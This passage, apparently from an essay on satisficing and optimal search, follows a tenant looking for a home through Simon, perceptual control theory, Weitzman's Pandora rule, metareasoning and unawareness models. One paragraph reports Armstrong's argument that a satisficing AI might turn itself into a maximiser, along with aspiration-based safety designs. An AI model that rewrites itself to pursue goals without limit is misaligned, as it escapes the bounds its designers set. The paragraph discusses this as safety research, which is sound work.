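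In an appendix, Simon worked out the acceptance price that would give the house seller the highest average receipts. To use this result, the seller needs almost complete knowledge of how probable each offer is on every future day. (Later theories of optimal search derive a stopping point from what the searcher knows about offers and the cost of looking.) A seller without this knowledge can start with a high price, watch what buyers offer, and adjust his price until he gets an offer he accepts, without calculating any probabilities. Simon called this a "more bumbling kind of rationality" and thought people could manage it in a wide range of circumstances.

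### The foraging organism

One might expect such a crude procedure to do badly. Simon's 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, describes a world in which it does very well. An organism lives in a branching maze where a few of the junctions hold food. It wanders at random until it sees some, goes straight there and eats. The calculation of its chances uses four quantities:

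- *p*, the fraction of junctions that hold food;
- *d*, the number of paths leading on from each junction;
- *v*, the number of moves ahead the organism can see;
- *H*, the number of moves it can make between meals without starving.

Each move brings about *d*ᵛ new junctions into view at the edge of its sight. Once it sees food, it needs *v* moves to get there, so it has *H* − *v* moves in which to spot some. It starves if none of the junctions that come into view during those moves holds food, and the probability of this is

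*Q* = (1 − *p*)^((*H* − *v*)*d*ᵛ).

Suppose only one junction in 10,000 holds food, ten paths lead on from each, and the organism can see three moves ahead and survive for 100. Each move then reveals 1,000 new junctions. Over 97 moves it sees 97,000 junctions, and its chance of starving before the next meal is about 1 in 16,000. If it could see only two moves ahead, each move would reveal 100 junctions, and the chance would rise to about 3 in 8. *Simon’s satisficing forager model on a lattice*, which simulates a loose version of the model on a computer, also shows that vision matters where resources are rare, and that moving fairly directly is important.

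The organism never compares one heap of food with another. Simon extended the model to several needs, such as food and water, and argued that the organism could meet them without a utility function or a rate of exchange between them. He connects this with natural selection in a passage from his autobiography that Collins quotes in *Simon's Models of My Life*. Selection predicts only that survivors are fit enough to beat their competitors.

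This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an agent can't act sensibly without a list of its options. The organism has no list of heaps and doesn't need one, because it knows what food is, recognises it on sight, and knows that moving about brings more of the maze into view. The heaps are options it hasn't examined yet. But if the maze were full of an edible root that the organism didn't recognise as food, it could starve with the root within reach, and the formula would count only the heaps it could recognise.

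### Tolerances and perceptual control

pjeby's version of satisficing comes from perceptual control theory, which the American control theorist William Powers set out in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). Powers's basic unit works like a thermostat. It compares what the agent perceives with a reference level and produces action that reduces the difference. People have many such loops, and on this theory they act to control what they perceive. pjeby's tolerances turn each reference level into a range.

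In the LessWrong discussion, pjeby applied this to choosing an ice cream. On this account, the customer thinks of a flavour and checks whether it would push anything she monitors out of range, rather than adding up price, taste and nutrition into a score. One costs too much, another has nuts that will give her indigestion, and a third is too big. Even a person who insists on the best fits the account, because "am I sure this is the best?" can be one of the things she monitors. Another participant said he would comfortably spend at most about 90 seconds on such a choice, and described this limit as a tolerance for overthinking.

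In the tolerance version, unlike Simon's, a breach can start a search, because the agent monitors its tolerances all the time. Simon's aspiration levels apply to options the agent is already examining. Suppose the tenant is settled in the flat above the bar and isn't thinking about moving. If the council grants the late licence and the noise becomes more than she can bear, she begins to look for another home. The tolerance model offers an account of how "look for another home" gets onto her list, where the expected-utility rule can then rank it correctly.

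One defender of utility replied that a utility function could represent all this. Set utility equal to minus the amount by which the agent's tolerances are exceeded, and an agent that maximises utility will keep everything within range. With several tolerances, the function might be

*u* = −Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ,

where *e*ᵢ is how far quantity *i* lies outside its range and *w*ᵢ is a weight. pjeby's objection was to treating the excesses as interchangeable. If a flat is five decibels too loud and £50 too expensive, the function needs a price in pounds for each decibel. pjeby thought that people do make such trade-offs, but consciously, and in a way that resembles barter more than spending money.

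The defender is right that the function works if the weights exist. If they don't, it relies on comparisons that the agent doesn't make. But this dispute is about how to evaluate a flat the tenant is already considering, and neither side's formula adds other flats for the tenant to consider.

### When several options pass, or none does

Perplexed, who had defended utility in the discussion, asked pjeby what the agent does when several options would leave everything within tolerance, and what it does when none would.

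pjeby's answer to how we choose among several acceptable options was "Whatever occurs to us first." This requires no calculation, but it makes the choice depend on the order of the options, as in the table above, and someone else may control that order. A letting agent who knows how the tenant's standard falls could show her two dismal flats first, lowering her standard from 70 to 60, and then let her a flat worth exactly 60, which she would have refused if she had seen it first.

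One participant instead wanted to combine tolerances with utilities. When an acceptable flavour is available, he briefly weighs the ones on offer and picks one that scores well, though not necessarily the best. This avoids some bad results with little effort, and he only has to compare the options that have turned up, so he doesn't need a complete list. But it brings back the weighing of one goal against another, which Simon and pjeby had hoped to avoid.

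When no option is acceptable, pjeby said, people waffle or try to avoid deciding. pjeby's example was the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which every choice leads to somebody's death. This seems plausible as a description of people, but it can be a terrible policy because putting off a decision has consequences too. If the tenant's lease runs out on Friday and she keeps waffling because no flat meets her standard, she will have nowhere to live on Saturday.

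The participant who weighed his ice creams suggested that stress would broaden what the person finds acceptable and lead her to plan ahead so that the same thing doesn't happen again. Broadening what is acceptable is close to Simon's falling aspiration level. Simon noted that lowering the standard tends to guarantee that a solution exists, since some option will meet a low enough standard, but that option may be poor. Simon also said the agent could keep her standard and widen the set of options she considers. That preserves the quality of what she accepts, but it takes time, and she needs a source of new options.

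### Where do the candidates come from?

An agent with a threshold can decide when to stop searching without a complete list of options. But the agent still needs some way to find options to test against the threshold. For example, a tenant who only views flats will never consider a houseboat, whatever her threshold is.

Suppose she sets her aspiration level at 85 and refuses to lower it. No flat in the city is worth that much to her. The houseboat, worth 90, would pass, but she could view every flat and still not find it. If she lowers her level instead, she will eventually accept a flat and stop searching. She may then never learn that she missed an option, because repeated failure was her best sign that she should think beyond flats, and lowering the level ended the failures.

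Simon described two competing ways to adjust. Some agents mainly change their aspiration level, while others mainly change the range of options they consider. He called the second kind more persistent. He wrote that it would make sense to ask how persistent an agent ought to be if she could measure her pay-offs and the cost of finding options on one scale, but his central argument was that she usually can't.

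He also had some evidence that people widen the range. He gave students and friends a problem about a hot-dog stand, devised by the economist Franco Modigliani, in which the pay-off depends heavily on an uncertain event. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the options in the problem. They disliked an option that promised either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the chances, and tried to invent others that depended less on the event. Here dissatisfaction does seem to have led people to options that nobody had listed. But Simon offered this as "crude empiricism", with no counts, and it doesn't tell us how they came up with their inventions. (Later experiments have studied how people generate options more systematically.)

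Simon's formal treatment of widening is less satisfactory. He suggested treating an option outside the considered set as one that, for all the agent knows, could lead to any outcome. She can then bring it into consideration by gathering information about it. This works for the unseen flat, since the tenant can ring the letting agent. It doesn't work for the houseboat, because she must have the idea of living on a boat before she can gather information about it. Simon's notation doesn't distinguish an option the agent hasn't thought of from one she has thought of but knows nothing about.

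Perceptual control theory has a source of new behaviour, which Powers called reorganisation. When some important quantity stays out of range and nothing the agent knows how to do will correct it, the system begins to change its own connections at random. It keeps changing them while things get worse and slows down as things improve. This can produce behaviour the agent had never conceived of, because the process doesn't need a description of the behaviour beforehand. It may also be slow, and dangerous when mistakes can do serious harm. A frustrated tenant who starts taking random walks after work might come across the canal, or she might walk for a year without finding it.

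The ice cream exchange points to other people as a more common source of new options. pjeby asked the participant who claimed to maximise whether he ever invented new flavours to do better than the ones on offer. The participant replied that he often mixed flavours, and that chefs were already inventing new ones about as quickly as he could think of them. Similarly, a friend who mentioned houseboats would solve the tenant's problem.

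A maximiser could use all these sources equally well. If a random walk or a friend puts the houseboat on the tenant's list, she can compare it with her flat by expected utility or test it against an aspiration level, and she will prefer it either way. Finding options is separate from judging them, and satisficing is mainly a way of judging them. pjeby was right that a satisficer doesn't have to know that it has all the options, but that doesn't mean satisficing finds the missing ones.

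The satisficer's one advantage is that an option she doesn't know about is less likely to prove her judgement wrong, because she claims only that her choice meets her standard. Suppose the tenant sets her standard at 60, takes a flat worth 62, and later hears about a better houseboat. Her judgement that the flat met her standard remains correct, but she would have been wrong to judge it the best home in the city. She may still raise her standard and wish she had heard about houseboats sooner.

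Simon later gave a more general defence in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). He described two ways to build a model that a business can use. One can simplify the world until the best decision can be computed, or keep more of the real world in the model and look for a decision that is good enough. He also discussed the law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance as the frictionless plane ignores friction. Economists had cited the law as proof that a good theory can have unrealistic assumptions. Simon answered that it gives good results just where ignoring the air is close to realistic.

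The same goes for assuming a complete list. But keeping more of the world in the model helps only with features that the modeller has noticed. A firm could satisfice using a model of its market that includes hundreds of details about costs and customers but omits a product that would have kept the firm in business.

### Knowingly taking the worse option

Some philosophers have made a stronger claim for satisficing. Michael Slote argued in the 1980s that it can be rational to turn down a better option when one already has enough. Suppose the letting agent offers the tenant two homes, worth 62 and 66, when her standard is 60. She has looked at both and could have either at no extra cost. On Slote's view, it may be reasonable for her to take the one worth 62 because it is good enough. This is a separate matter from when to stop looking, because the search is over and she knows which home she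 would like better. Simon's house seller, by contrast, takes the highest of the offers in hand.

David Schmidtz, in *Rationality within Reason* (1992), defended satisficing as a way of pursuing one goal among many. An hour the tenant spends looking for a slightly better flat is an hour she can't spend on her work or her friends, so settling for a good enough flat may make her life go better as a whole. This is a strong case for stopping early, but it gives her no reason to take the home worth 62 when she could just as easily take the one worth 66. Both homes are good enough, so that can't explain why she would prefer the worse one. She would need some further reason, such as wanting to leave the better home for somebody else, and then the score of 66 left out something that mattered to her.

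Michael Byron, in *Satisficing and Optimality* (1998), used this sort of defence to argue that satisficing isn't a rival to maximising. If the tenant settles for a good enough flat because it will leave her better off overall, she is still aiming for the best overall result, and satisficing is her method. Byron seems right about someone who can list the different ways of dividing her time and knows roughly what each would bring, but that list can have gaps too. For an agent who can't draw one up, Byron's argument may show what would justify her stopping rule without showing that she could have worked it out by maximising.

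Designers of artificial agents are also interested in satisficing because a program that accepts a good enough result might be less dangerous than one that pursues a goal without limit. Stuart Armstrong argued against relying on this in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 LessWrong post. A program that accepts any plan with high enough expected utility may accept a plan to turn itself into a maximiser, since a maximiser would probably reach the threshold and nothing in the program's standard counts against the change. More recently, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed aspiration-based designs, in which the agent aims for an expected result within a set range. At each step it chooses among actions that keep the target within reach. Overshooting the range counts as a miss, just as falling short does, so the agent has no incentive to get as much as possible. But to work out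 which results it can reach, the agent needs a model that already lists its actions in each situation. These designs therefore limit how hard it pursues a goal but don't help it find actions the model leaves out.

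## Can expected-utility theory say when to stop looking?

When the tenant searched with an aspiration level, she had no particular reason to start at 70 or to come down in steps of 5. A defender of expected utility can give her a reason for her standard by counting another viewing as one of her options. She should keep viewing flats as long as the expected utility of doing so is higher than the utility of the best home she has found. Economists have studied such problems since the early 1960s, and under certain assumptions the answer is simple.

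### What one more look is worth

Suppose each viewing lowers the tenant's utility by *c*, measured on the same scale as her ratings of flats. The values of the flats are independent draws from a distribution *F* that she knows, and she can always go back to a flat she has seen. If the best flat so far is worth *y*, finding one worth *x* > *y* improves her best option by *x* − *y*, and any other flat leaves it unchanged.

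The average improvement from one more look shrinks as *y* rises, because fewer flats can beat what she already has. The *reservation value*, *z*, is the point at which the average improvement exactly equals the cost:

*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)]

Here *X* is the value of the next flat, and E is the average over the distribution *F*. The cost of a look equals the average amount by which the next flat's value exceeds *z*, counting the excess as zero when the value is below *z*. She should look again if her best flat so far is worth less than *z* and stop if it is worth more.

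It may seem short-sighted to consider a single further look when she could take ten. Dean, in *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1*, shows why it isn't by working backwards from the end of the search:

1. With one flat left to see, she should look if her best is below *z* and stop if it is above.
2. With two flats left and a best below *z*, she should look, because one look is worth its cost and she can stop after it.
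3. With two flats left and a best above *z*, she knows that she would stop after the next flat whatever it turned out to be worth, since her best can't fall. Looking now would therefore mean exactly one more look, which costs more than it gains.

The same reasoning works for three flats, four flats and so on, so *z* doesn't depend on how many are left.

Now suppose that flats in her city are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A draw beats *z* with probability (100 − *z*)/100, and when it does, it beats it by (100 − *z*)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the condition

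(100 − *z*)²/200 = *c*.

If a viewing costs her 2, then (100 − *z*)² = 400 and *z* = 80. If it costs 8, then (100 − *z*)² = 1,600 and *z* = 60.

If each viewing costs 2, she holds out for a flat worth more than 80. One flat in five is, so she views five on average (assuming the supply doesn't run out) and pays 10 for the viewings. The flat she accepts is worth 90 on average, for a net 80. If each viewing costs 8, she views two and a half flats on average, pays 20, and accepts one worth 80 on average, for a net 60. Both net values equal *z*, so the reservation value is also what the whole search is worth to her before she begins.

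The tenant about to sign the lease worth 55 should therefore look again. One more viewing has an expected gain of 45²/200, or about 10, and costs 2. If she searched optimally, she could expect 80 after costs, which is 25 more than the lease is worth.

### Satisficing as the best rule

The tenant's best plan is to look at flats one after another and take the first that is worth more than 80. This is a satisficing rule, and Dean presents the argument as deriving Simon's procedure from the assumption that people optimise. The standard follows from the cost of looking and the distribution of flats, so it is no longer arbitrary. The example also illustrates Byron's claim that someone who settles for good enough may be maximising overall.

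The derived standard differs from Simon's aspiration level in some ways. It doesn't fall after a run of bad flats, because she already knows what flats are like and learns nothing from bad luck. It falls when looking becomes more expensive. It rises when flats vary more, at least for most ordinary distributions, because a wider spread means more very good flats and she can ignore the very bad ones. It stays the same whether the city has 40 flats or 4,000.

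People don't follow all of this. Dean describes experiments he ran with Caplin and Martin. Each option was a sum written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", and was worth its total. Participants choosing from ten short sums missed the best one 7% of the time. Those choosing from 40 longer sums missed it 65% of the time, though nobody hurried them.

In another version of the experiment, participants could change their selection as often as they liked, and the computer recorded whichever sum they had selected at a random moment within two minutes. This gave them a reason to keep the best sum they had found selected at all times, so the researchers could see the search as it happened. People mostly moved from worse sums to better ones and stopped once they had found one above some threshold. The researchers estimated these thresholds:

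| Sums on the list | Short sums | Long sums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 15.5 | 10.8 |

As the theory predicts, the thresholds are lower for long sums, which take more effort to check. But they also rise with the length of the list, which they shouldn't do in the simple model. So these participants seem to have searched like satisficers, though not with the standard that is optimal in the simple model. Every option was on the screen, so the experiment concerns options that people haven't examined, not options they haven't thought of.

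The derivation has the same limit. To work out 80, the tenant needs to know what a viewing costs and how the values of flats vary. She can use the result to decide when to stop looking at flats, but she can't learn from it whether the best homes are on the canal.

A good search among familiar options can still reduce what she loses by overlooking others. At a cost of 2, the flat she accepts is worth 90 on average, as much as the houseboat she never considered. But in a city where no flat is worth more than 60 to her, the same method would give her a lower standard. She would accept a flat worth far less than the houseboat and see no sign that anything was wrong.

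### Options of different kinds

So far the tenant has had no reason to view one flat before another. In practice, she may have to choose between a new block, where the flats are much alike, and an old house, where they vary widely. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved the problem of searching among sources that differ.

In Weitzman's story, Pandora has a number of closed boxes. Each contains a reward that she doesn't know, and each has its own probability distribution, opening cost and delay before she learns what is inside. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and can stop whenever she likes and keep the best reward she has found. Every box gets its own reservation value (Weitzman's term is "reservation price"). If there is no delay, it comes from the same equation as before, with that box's own cost and distribution. Her best strategy then has two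 parts:

- When she opens a box, she should open the closed box with the highest reservation value.
- She should stop when the best reward she has found is higher than the reservation value of every closed box.

This rule is convenient because each box's number depends on that box alone. Pandora doesn't have to compare every possible order of opening, with a different plan for every possible result, which would soon become unmanageable as the number of boxes grew.

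The order can be surprising. Weitzman imagines a research department that could develop two technologies, alpha and omega, either of which would make the same product more cheaply. The department would use only one even if it developed both. The interest rate is 10% per period.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
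| Value as the only project | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation value | about 56 | about 58 |

The department should start with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, faster and less risky, with a higher average saving and a better worst case. A plan that begins with omega is worth 56.3, while the best plan that begins with alpha is worth 55.9. If omega succeeds, the department can stop without paying for alpha, and if it fails, the department can still try alpha. Omega's bad outcome therefore matters less than it seems to, and in general the lower end of a box's distribution doesn't affect the box's place in the order.

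Weitzman proved the rule by showing that changing the order can improve any plan that opens a box with a lower reservation value first. According to *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), Kleinberg and colleagues found another way to understand the rule almost forty years later, and their approach opened new directions for research. Roughly, an investor pays the cost of opening a box in return for anything it yields above its reservation value. By the definition of that value, the investor breaks even on average, as long as Pandora always takes a reward that exceeds it. Pandora then opens boxes for free but can never keep more than the reservation value from any of them, so she has good reason to start with the box whose reservation value is highest.

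The rule can cope with a houseboat if the tenant has thought of one. Suppose she believes that there is a one in four chance that a boat would suit her, in which case it would be worth 90, and that otherwise it would be worth nothing. Weitzman shows that when a box holds either a reward *R*, with probability *p*, or nothing, its reservation value is

*z* = *R* − *c*/*p*.

If visiting the boat costs 2, this comes to 90 − 8 = 82. That is higher than the 80 for a flat, so she should visit the boat first, even though a boat is worth only 22.5 to her on average and a flat is worth 50. A maximiser can therefore try a long shot first if it is on her list. But if she has never thought of living on a boat, there is no box for it, and she has no probability or value to put into the formula. Her figure of 80 for the flats would still be correct, and she would follow Weitzman's rule without a mistake,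 but she would never visit the boat.

Weitzman acknowledged that his model leaves out, among other things, new opportunities that turn up at random, searching in several places at once, and abandoning a project halfway. He also noted that the rule can fail if Pandora is allowed to open only some of the boxes. In the research example, for instance, a department that could afford only one project should choose alpha.

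Other economists have since let the searcher pay to add new boxes. This comes closer to what pjeby wanted, because the list can now grow during the search. But to decide whether to expand it, she needs probabilities for the kinds of box that might arrive. The tenant could use such a model to decide whether to ring another letting agent, because she knows what letting agents offer. But a searcher's probabilities can't include a kind of box she has never imagined until one arrives.

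### Learning while searching

The tenant may not know how flats in her city vary. Weitzman assumed that she does, and that she learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one. He thought the best strategy could become very complicated when the boxes are related, because a box might be worth opening mainly for what it reveals about the rest.

Suppose she has just arrived in a city where the values of flats are spread evenly either from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 50, and she thinks the two ranges are equally likely. A viewing costs 2. She sees three flats, all worth less than 50, and the best is worth 45. Each flat below 50 halves the odds that the range goes up to 100, so the probability of that range has dropped from a half to one in nine.

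If she looked at one more flat and then stopped whatever happened, her average gain would be about 1.9, slightly less than the cost. But a flat worth more than 50 would prove that she was in the good city, where she could keep looking until she found one worth at least 80. Including that possibility raises her average gain to about 2.4, so she should see a fourth flat. If that is also worth less than 50, she should stop and take the best flat she has seen.

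Her search differs in three ways from one with a known distribution. Seeing one more flat can be worthwhile even if she probably won't want it, because she learns about the others. Her standard also falls after bad results, as Simon said an aspiration level does, but here it falls because those results give her reason to expect less from the remaining flats. And she may go back and take the flat worth 45 that she passed over earlier, whereas with identical boxes and a known distribution she would never return to a flat she had turned down unless she had seen them all.

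The best rule is sometimes still simple. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, studied a searcher who learns as she goes and can tell her opportunities apart. For a large class of learning rules, reservation prices still determine which alternative she should sample next and when she should stop.

So expected-utility theory can relax the requirement that the tenant know the distribution of flats. What she needs instead is a set of distributions that might be the true one, with a probability for each. She can learn that flats here are worse than she hoped because "worse than I hoped" was already one of her hypotheses. No number of viewings would teach her about houseboats in this model. (Whether she could put a value on options that she can't describe is a separate question.)

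### Deciding how to decide

pjeby had a further objection to the idea that a maximiser can decide to look for more information. When another participant suggested measuring the uncertainty in each option's utility, pjeby answered that the agent would then need a separate system to manage that uncertainty. The options of the second system might be uncertain too, so the agent would need a third. The participant replied that he had never claimed that the design would be simple, only that an agent with a utility function could be indecisive. For pjeby, this gave away the main attraction of utility functions. Human brains, in pjeby's view, consider actions, ways of choosing actions, and ways of choosing those ways all in the same process.

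The objection is too hasty if it is about viewing flats. "Sign the lease" and "view another flat" can be on the same list of options, and a tenant can compare them directly using the reservation value, so no second system is necessary. A problem arises when working out the reservation value takes effort. If the tenant would need an evening with a calculator to find it, she has to decide whether to spend the evening that way or guess. She could estimate how much better a calculated value would be than a guess, but making that estimate also takes time.

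In 1967, Savage considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Expected-utility theory requires her to act on everything that follows from what she knows, so she ought to compute the digit, even if the computation would cost more than she could win. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) opens with this passage.

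*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) presents the regress as a series of decision problems for someone choosing how much to save for retirement. In the basic problem, her options are amounts of money. But she could think first, in any of several ways, so we should add those ways of thinking to her options. She could also consider which way of thinking to use, which adds more options. The same reasoning seems to justify each addition, and the series has no obvious end.

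The statistician I. J. Good gave an early answer by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Type I rationality is maximising expected utility with no allowance for the effort of working it out. Type II rationality allows for that effort, so a person may be rational to stop short of a full calculation. This seems right as a standard, and it resolves Savage's worry that the theory requires a person to compute the digit of π. But it gives her no way to find out when more thinking is no longer worth the effort. If she has to calculate that, she must also decide how long to spend on that calculation, and the regress continues.

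The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made the idea more practical in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's eventual choice minus the loss from the time it takes. Suppose the tenant's value of 40 for the other flat was only a rough guess, and an hour's careful thought would change it to either 70 or 10, with equal probability. Half the time she would switch from the lease worth 55 and gain 15, so the hour would be worth 7.5 before subtracting the loss from the time spent. If careful thought could only change the figure to 50 or 30, the hour would be worth nothing, even if she learned a lot about the flat, because she would sign the same lease anyway.

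Calculating this value exactly could easily take longer than the computation it is meant to assess. Russell and Wefald therefore used approximations, such as considering one computation at a time and assuming that the agent will act straight after it. This is like estimating the value of one more look, but without the proof that considering only one look is enough. A program's designer can choose an approximation once, and the program can then apply it many times without checking whether it is the best one.

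The regress stops in the program because part of the program isn't up for decision while it is running. The designer may still wonder whether the approximation was a good choice, but can settle this by testing, and can spread that work over every decision the program will ever make. This approach doesn't help with missing options, because a computation can only change the program's estimate of an option it already represents.

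### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman wanted to know whether economists could, without contradiction, describe a person as making the best use of limited powers of thought. If she chooses her actions imperfectly because choosing well is hard, it seems odd to assume that she makes a perfect choice of *method* for choosing them.

In Lipman's example, a person can take either $100 or a prize that depends on a complicated formula. The prize could be, for example, nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can see the formula, so in one sense she knows what the prize is, but she can't see what the formula implies. Lipman represents her as unsure which state she is in, and one of the states she considers possible is mathematically impossible. By computing, she can rule out some of these states.

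We can then build up a description of her options in steps:

1. Start with the actions she can take, and with her uncertainty about how good each one is.
2. Add every procedure she could use to reduce that uncertainty, such as trying the formula on a calculator.
3. Add her uncertainty about those procedures. She may not know how long the calculation will take, or whether her calculator can do it.
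4. Add every procedure for reducing this new uncertainty, such as buying a book of algorithms, and carry on in the same way.

This process ends only if it reaches a *fixed point*, a set of options that already includes every way of resolving her uncertainty about the options in the set. Lipman showed that going through all the finite levels is not always enough to reach one. She might use a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on through every level. This combined procedure belongs to no finite level, so it is still missing after all of them. He therefore continued the construction with transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers.

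Lipman also had to limit how many levels of uncertainty a single computation can draw on. Without a limit, there would always be more possible computations than the states could describe, and no fixed point could exist. The limit can be an enormous infinite number, so it excludes very little. With this limit, the construction eventually reaches a level where there is nothing more to add. Lipman argues that we can then assume the person chooses whatever seems best to her, because the model already includes every way she might improve her view.

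This is an elegant answer to Savage. Allowing for the time and effort that thinking takes doesn't have to lead to a paradox, and a model of a limited agent who optimises isn't inconsistent. But the answer is for the modeller, since Lipman stresses that the modeller, not the agent, works through the levels. He also calls the result non-constructive, because it proves that a suitable description exists without showing how to find one. Even at the fixed point, no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure.

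The theorem places very few restrictions on how things seem to the agent, so we could probably describe whatever the tenant does as what seemed best to her. This makes the model rather like the wrapper, which could fit any behaviour. Lipman grants that useful predictions need further assumptions, and that a complete theory would have to explain where a person's first impressions come from.

Lipman's construction does not cover unconceived options. Every procedure, at every level, either goes on computing or ends in one of the actions from step 1. Higher levels add ways of assessing those actions but no new actions. If the modeller includes the houseboat, the model gives the tenant an initial impression of how good it is, though in fact she has none. If the modeller leaves it out, even an infinite series of levels won't add it. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*,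 later showed how to derive from an agent's preferences the states she considers. That work is also about people who don't know everything that follows from what they know, not about options they have never thought of.

### Does satisficing avoid the regress?

It would help pjeby's case if a satisficer never had to decide how to decide. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed something like this, saying that at some level of deliberation a person should stop and act, and that satisficing is the way to do it. Thorstad agrees that people should stop at some level, but he doesn't see how satisficing shows this. A satisficer needs an aspiration level, an order for examining options, and a way to adjust the aspiration level as results come in. She could deliberate about any of these, and then about how to deliberate. The tenant who started at 70 avoided this regress only because she didn't ask whether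 70 was a sensible aspiration level to start with.

This reply also applies to pjeby's single process. A brain that handles actions and methods together doesn't need a separate process for each level, and that may well be a better design. But at some point it must act without first considering whether to think further. A maximiser can do this too, as Russell and Wefald's programs did. So the regress isn't a reason to prefer tolerances to utilities, though it does mean that either kind of decision-maker needs some component that works without being chosen each time.

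Thorstad objects to solutions like Lipman's for a different reason. People who apply them to rationality tend to say that an action is rational if it results from the best way of deciding. Thorstad thinks we should judge the way of deciding separately from the action it produces. He uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. It may be rational not to check every quick answer, because checking takes effort and quick answers are usually fine. Even so, the answer "10 cents" is a mistake, and betting on it would be a bad idea.

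Thorstad therefore proposes assessing each level separately, by a maximising standard. Someone who needs a hotel for a conference might rationally decide by satisficing, and so reject an excellent $100 room six miles away because she had set a limit of five. He would call her method rational but her booking irrational. He thinks the levels pose several distinct problems rather than a regress, and that a person faces only the problems she can respond to. Twelfth-order deliberation, for instance, is probably never worth starting. At the lower levels, people often decide whether to think again by relying on feelings, such as a sense that an answer came too easily, rather than by calculating.

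Separating the levels seems to stop the regress for people much as a fixed approximation does for a program. It also gives a reasonable verdict on a tenant who searches well but has bad luck. But it still doesn't settle which options the lowest level includes. Thorstad judges a booking by comparing it with any other room. The tenant's choice was wrong if "any other home" includes the houseboat, and right if it includes only the homes she has in mind.

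### Sensitivity without calculation

Most of these authors are concerned with the effort of evaluating options. In *Decision Theory and the Rationality of Further Deliberation* (2002), eight years before pjeby's comment, the philosopher Igor Douven instead criticised the fiction that an agent is simply given her list of options. He argued that our verdict on her decision should depend partly on matters that this fiction leaves out, and that a theory can include them and still be recognisably Bayesian, in the sense that it uses the agent's own probabilities and utilities.

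An account like this deals with the worry that thinking of fewer options makes it easier to be rational. It lets us criticise someone who takes the first flat she sees when a little more thought was clearly worthwhile. But if she can meet this standard only by calculating the expected value of further thought, she faces Good's problem again, so the account doesn't stop the regress.

In *The Predicament of Choice*, Wedgwood (2017) proposes a way to avoid the calculation. He notes that people can't think of all their options, or even all those their evidence shows to be available, and can't choose an option they haven't thought of. A limited agent can therefore go wrong by choosing before she has considered enough options, or by wasting time looking for more when she already has enough. To be rational, she needs a background sensitivity to whether searching further has a higher expected value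 than deciding now, but she doesn't have to work this value out. On Wedgwood's view, every rational decision depends on mental dispositions that operate unconsciously.

A disposition of this kind stops the regress because having it isn't a decision. The tenant doesn't choose to feel uneasy about signing a lease after seeing two flats. We can ask whether her unease comes at the right times even if she never asked this herself. pjeby's agent with a low tolerance for not knowing all its options would have a similar disposition. The main difference is that Wedgwood uses expected value to judge whether the disposition is good, whereas pjeby only describes what happens when an agent has it.

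Wedgwood's proposal also helps with the two tenants who missed the houseboat. One of them passes the "to let" signs every morning. If the signs had no effect on her, she lacked the sensitivity Wedgwood describes, and we can criticise her for that without claiming that she should have put "think of other kinds of home" on an earlier list. The other tenant, a newcomer who had never seen a houseboat, may have been as sensitive as anyone could reasonably expect.

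The tenant who calculates a standard of 80 uses expected-utility theory to decide when to stop. Wedgwood's agent needn't use the theory at all, even though we judge her by it. This supports the defenders who said they were talking about rationality, but pjeby's point about design also holds, since whatever prompts her to search for options isn't a ranking of the options she has.

It is also harder to say what a good disposition would be for the newcomer than for someone choosing among flats. We can compare the flat-hunter's unease with the reservation value and say that she ought to feel it at 55 and not at 85. For a search that might turn up something the newcomer has never conceived of, we would need to know the search's expected value on her evidence, and none of her evidence is about houseboats. She may have some indirect evidence of the search's value, for instance if past searches have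 often surprised her. We can recognise gross failures, such as ignoring a row of signs, but we can't say how long she ought to go on wondering what other options there are until we can say how such evidence determines an expected value.

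## How do formal models represent something the agent has not thought of?

None of the tenant's calculations has included the houseboat. A modeller could try to include it without changing expected-utility theory by adding the possible event "there is a houseboat that would suit her" and having the tenant give it probability zero. She would then ignore houseboats, as she in fact does. Schipper (2009) reports in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* a referee's remark that many readers of this literature take unawareness to be little more than another name for a zero-probability belief.

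### Why probability zero is not enough

Someone who gives an event probability zero must give its negation probability one, and she will bet accordingly. Schipper's example is a buyer choosing among three contracts for the purchase of a firm. The firm may face a costly lawsuit, and the contracts differ only in a clause about it. The buyer ends up with these amounts:

| | If there is a lawsuit | If there is no lawsuit |
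|---|---|---|
| Contract 1 | 80 | 100 |
| Contract 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Contract 3 | 100 | 80 |

A buyer who is certain of no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but prefers contract 2 to contract 3. A buyer who is certain of a lawsuit prefers contract 2 to contract 1. Suppose the documents are long and the buyer has missed the clause. She thinks each contract is worth 100, so she is indifferent among all three. No probability of a lawsuit can explain this, because the lawsuit and its absence would both need probability zero, but their probabilities must add up to one.

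Probability zero also causes trouble when the agent learns something. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can never raise a probability of zero. A tenant who gave houseboats probability zero would still do so while a friend showed her round one, whereas a tenant who had never thought of houseboats would start forming an opinion as soon as her friend mentioned them.

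### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

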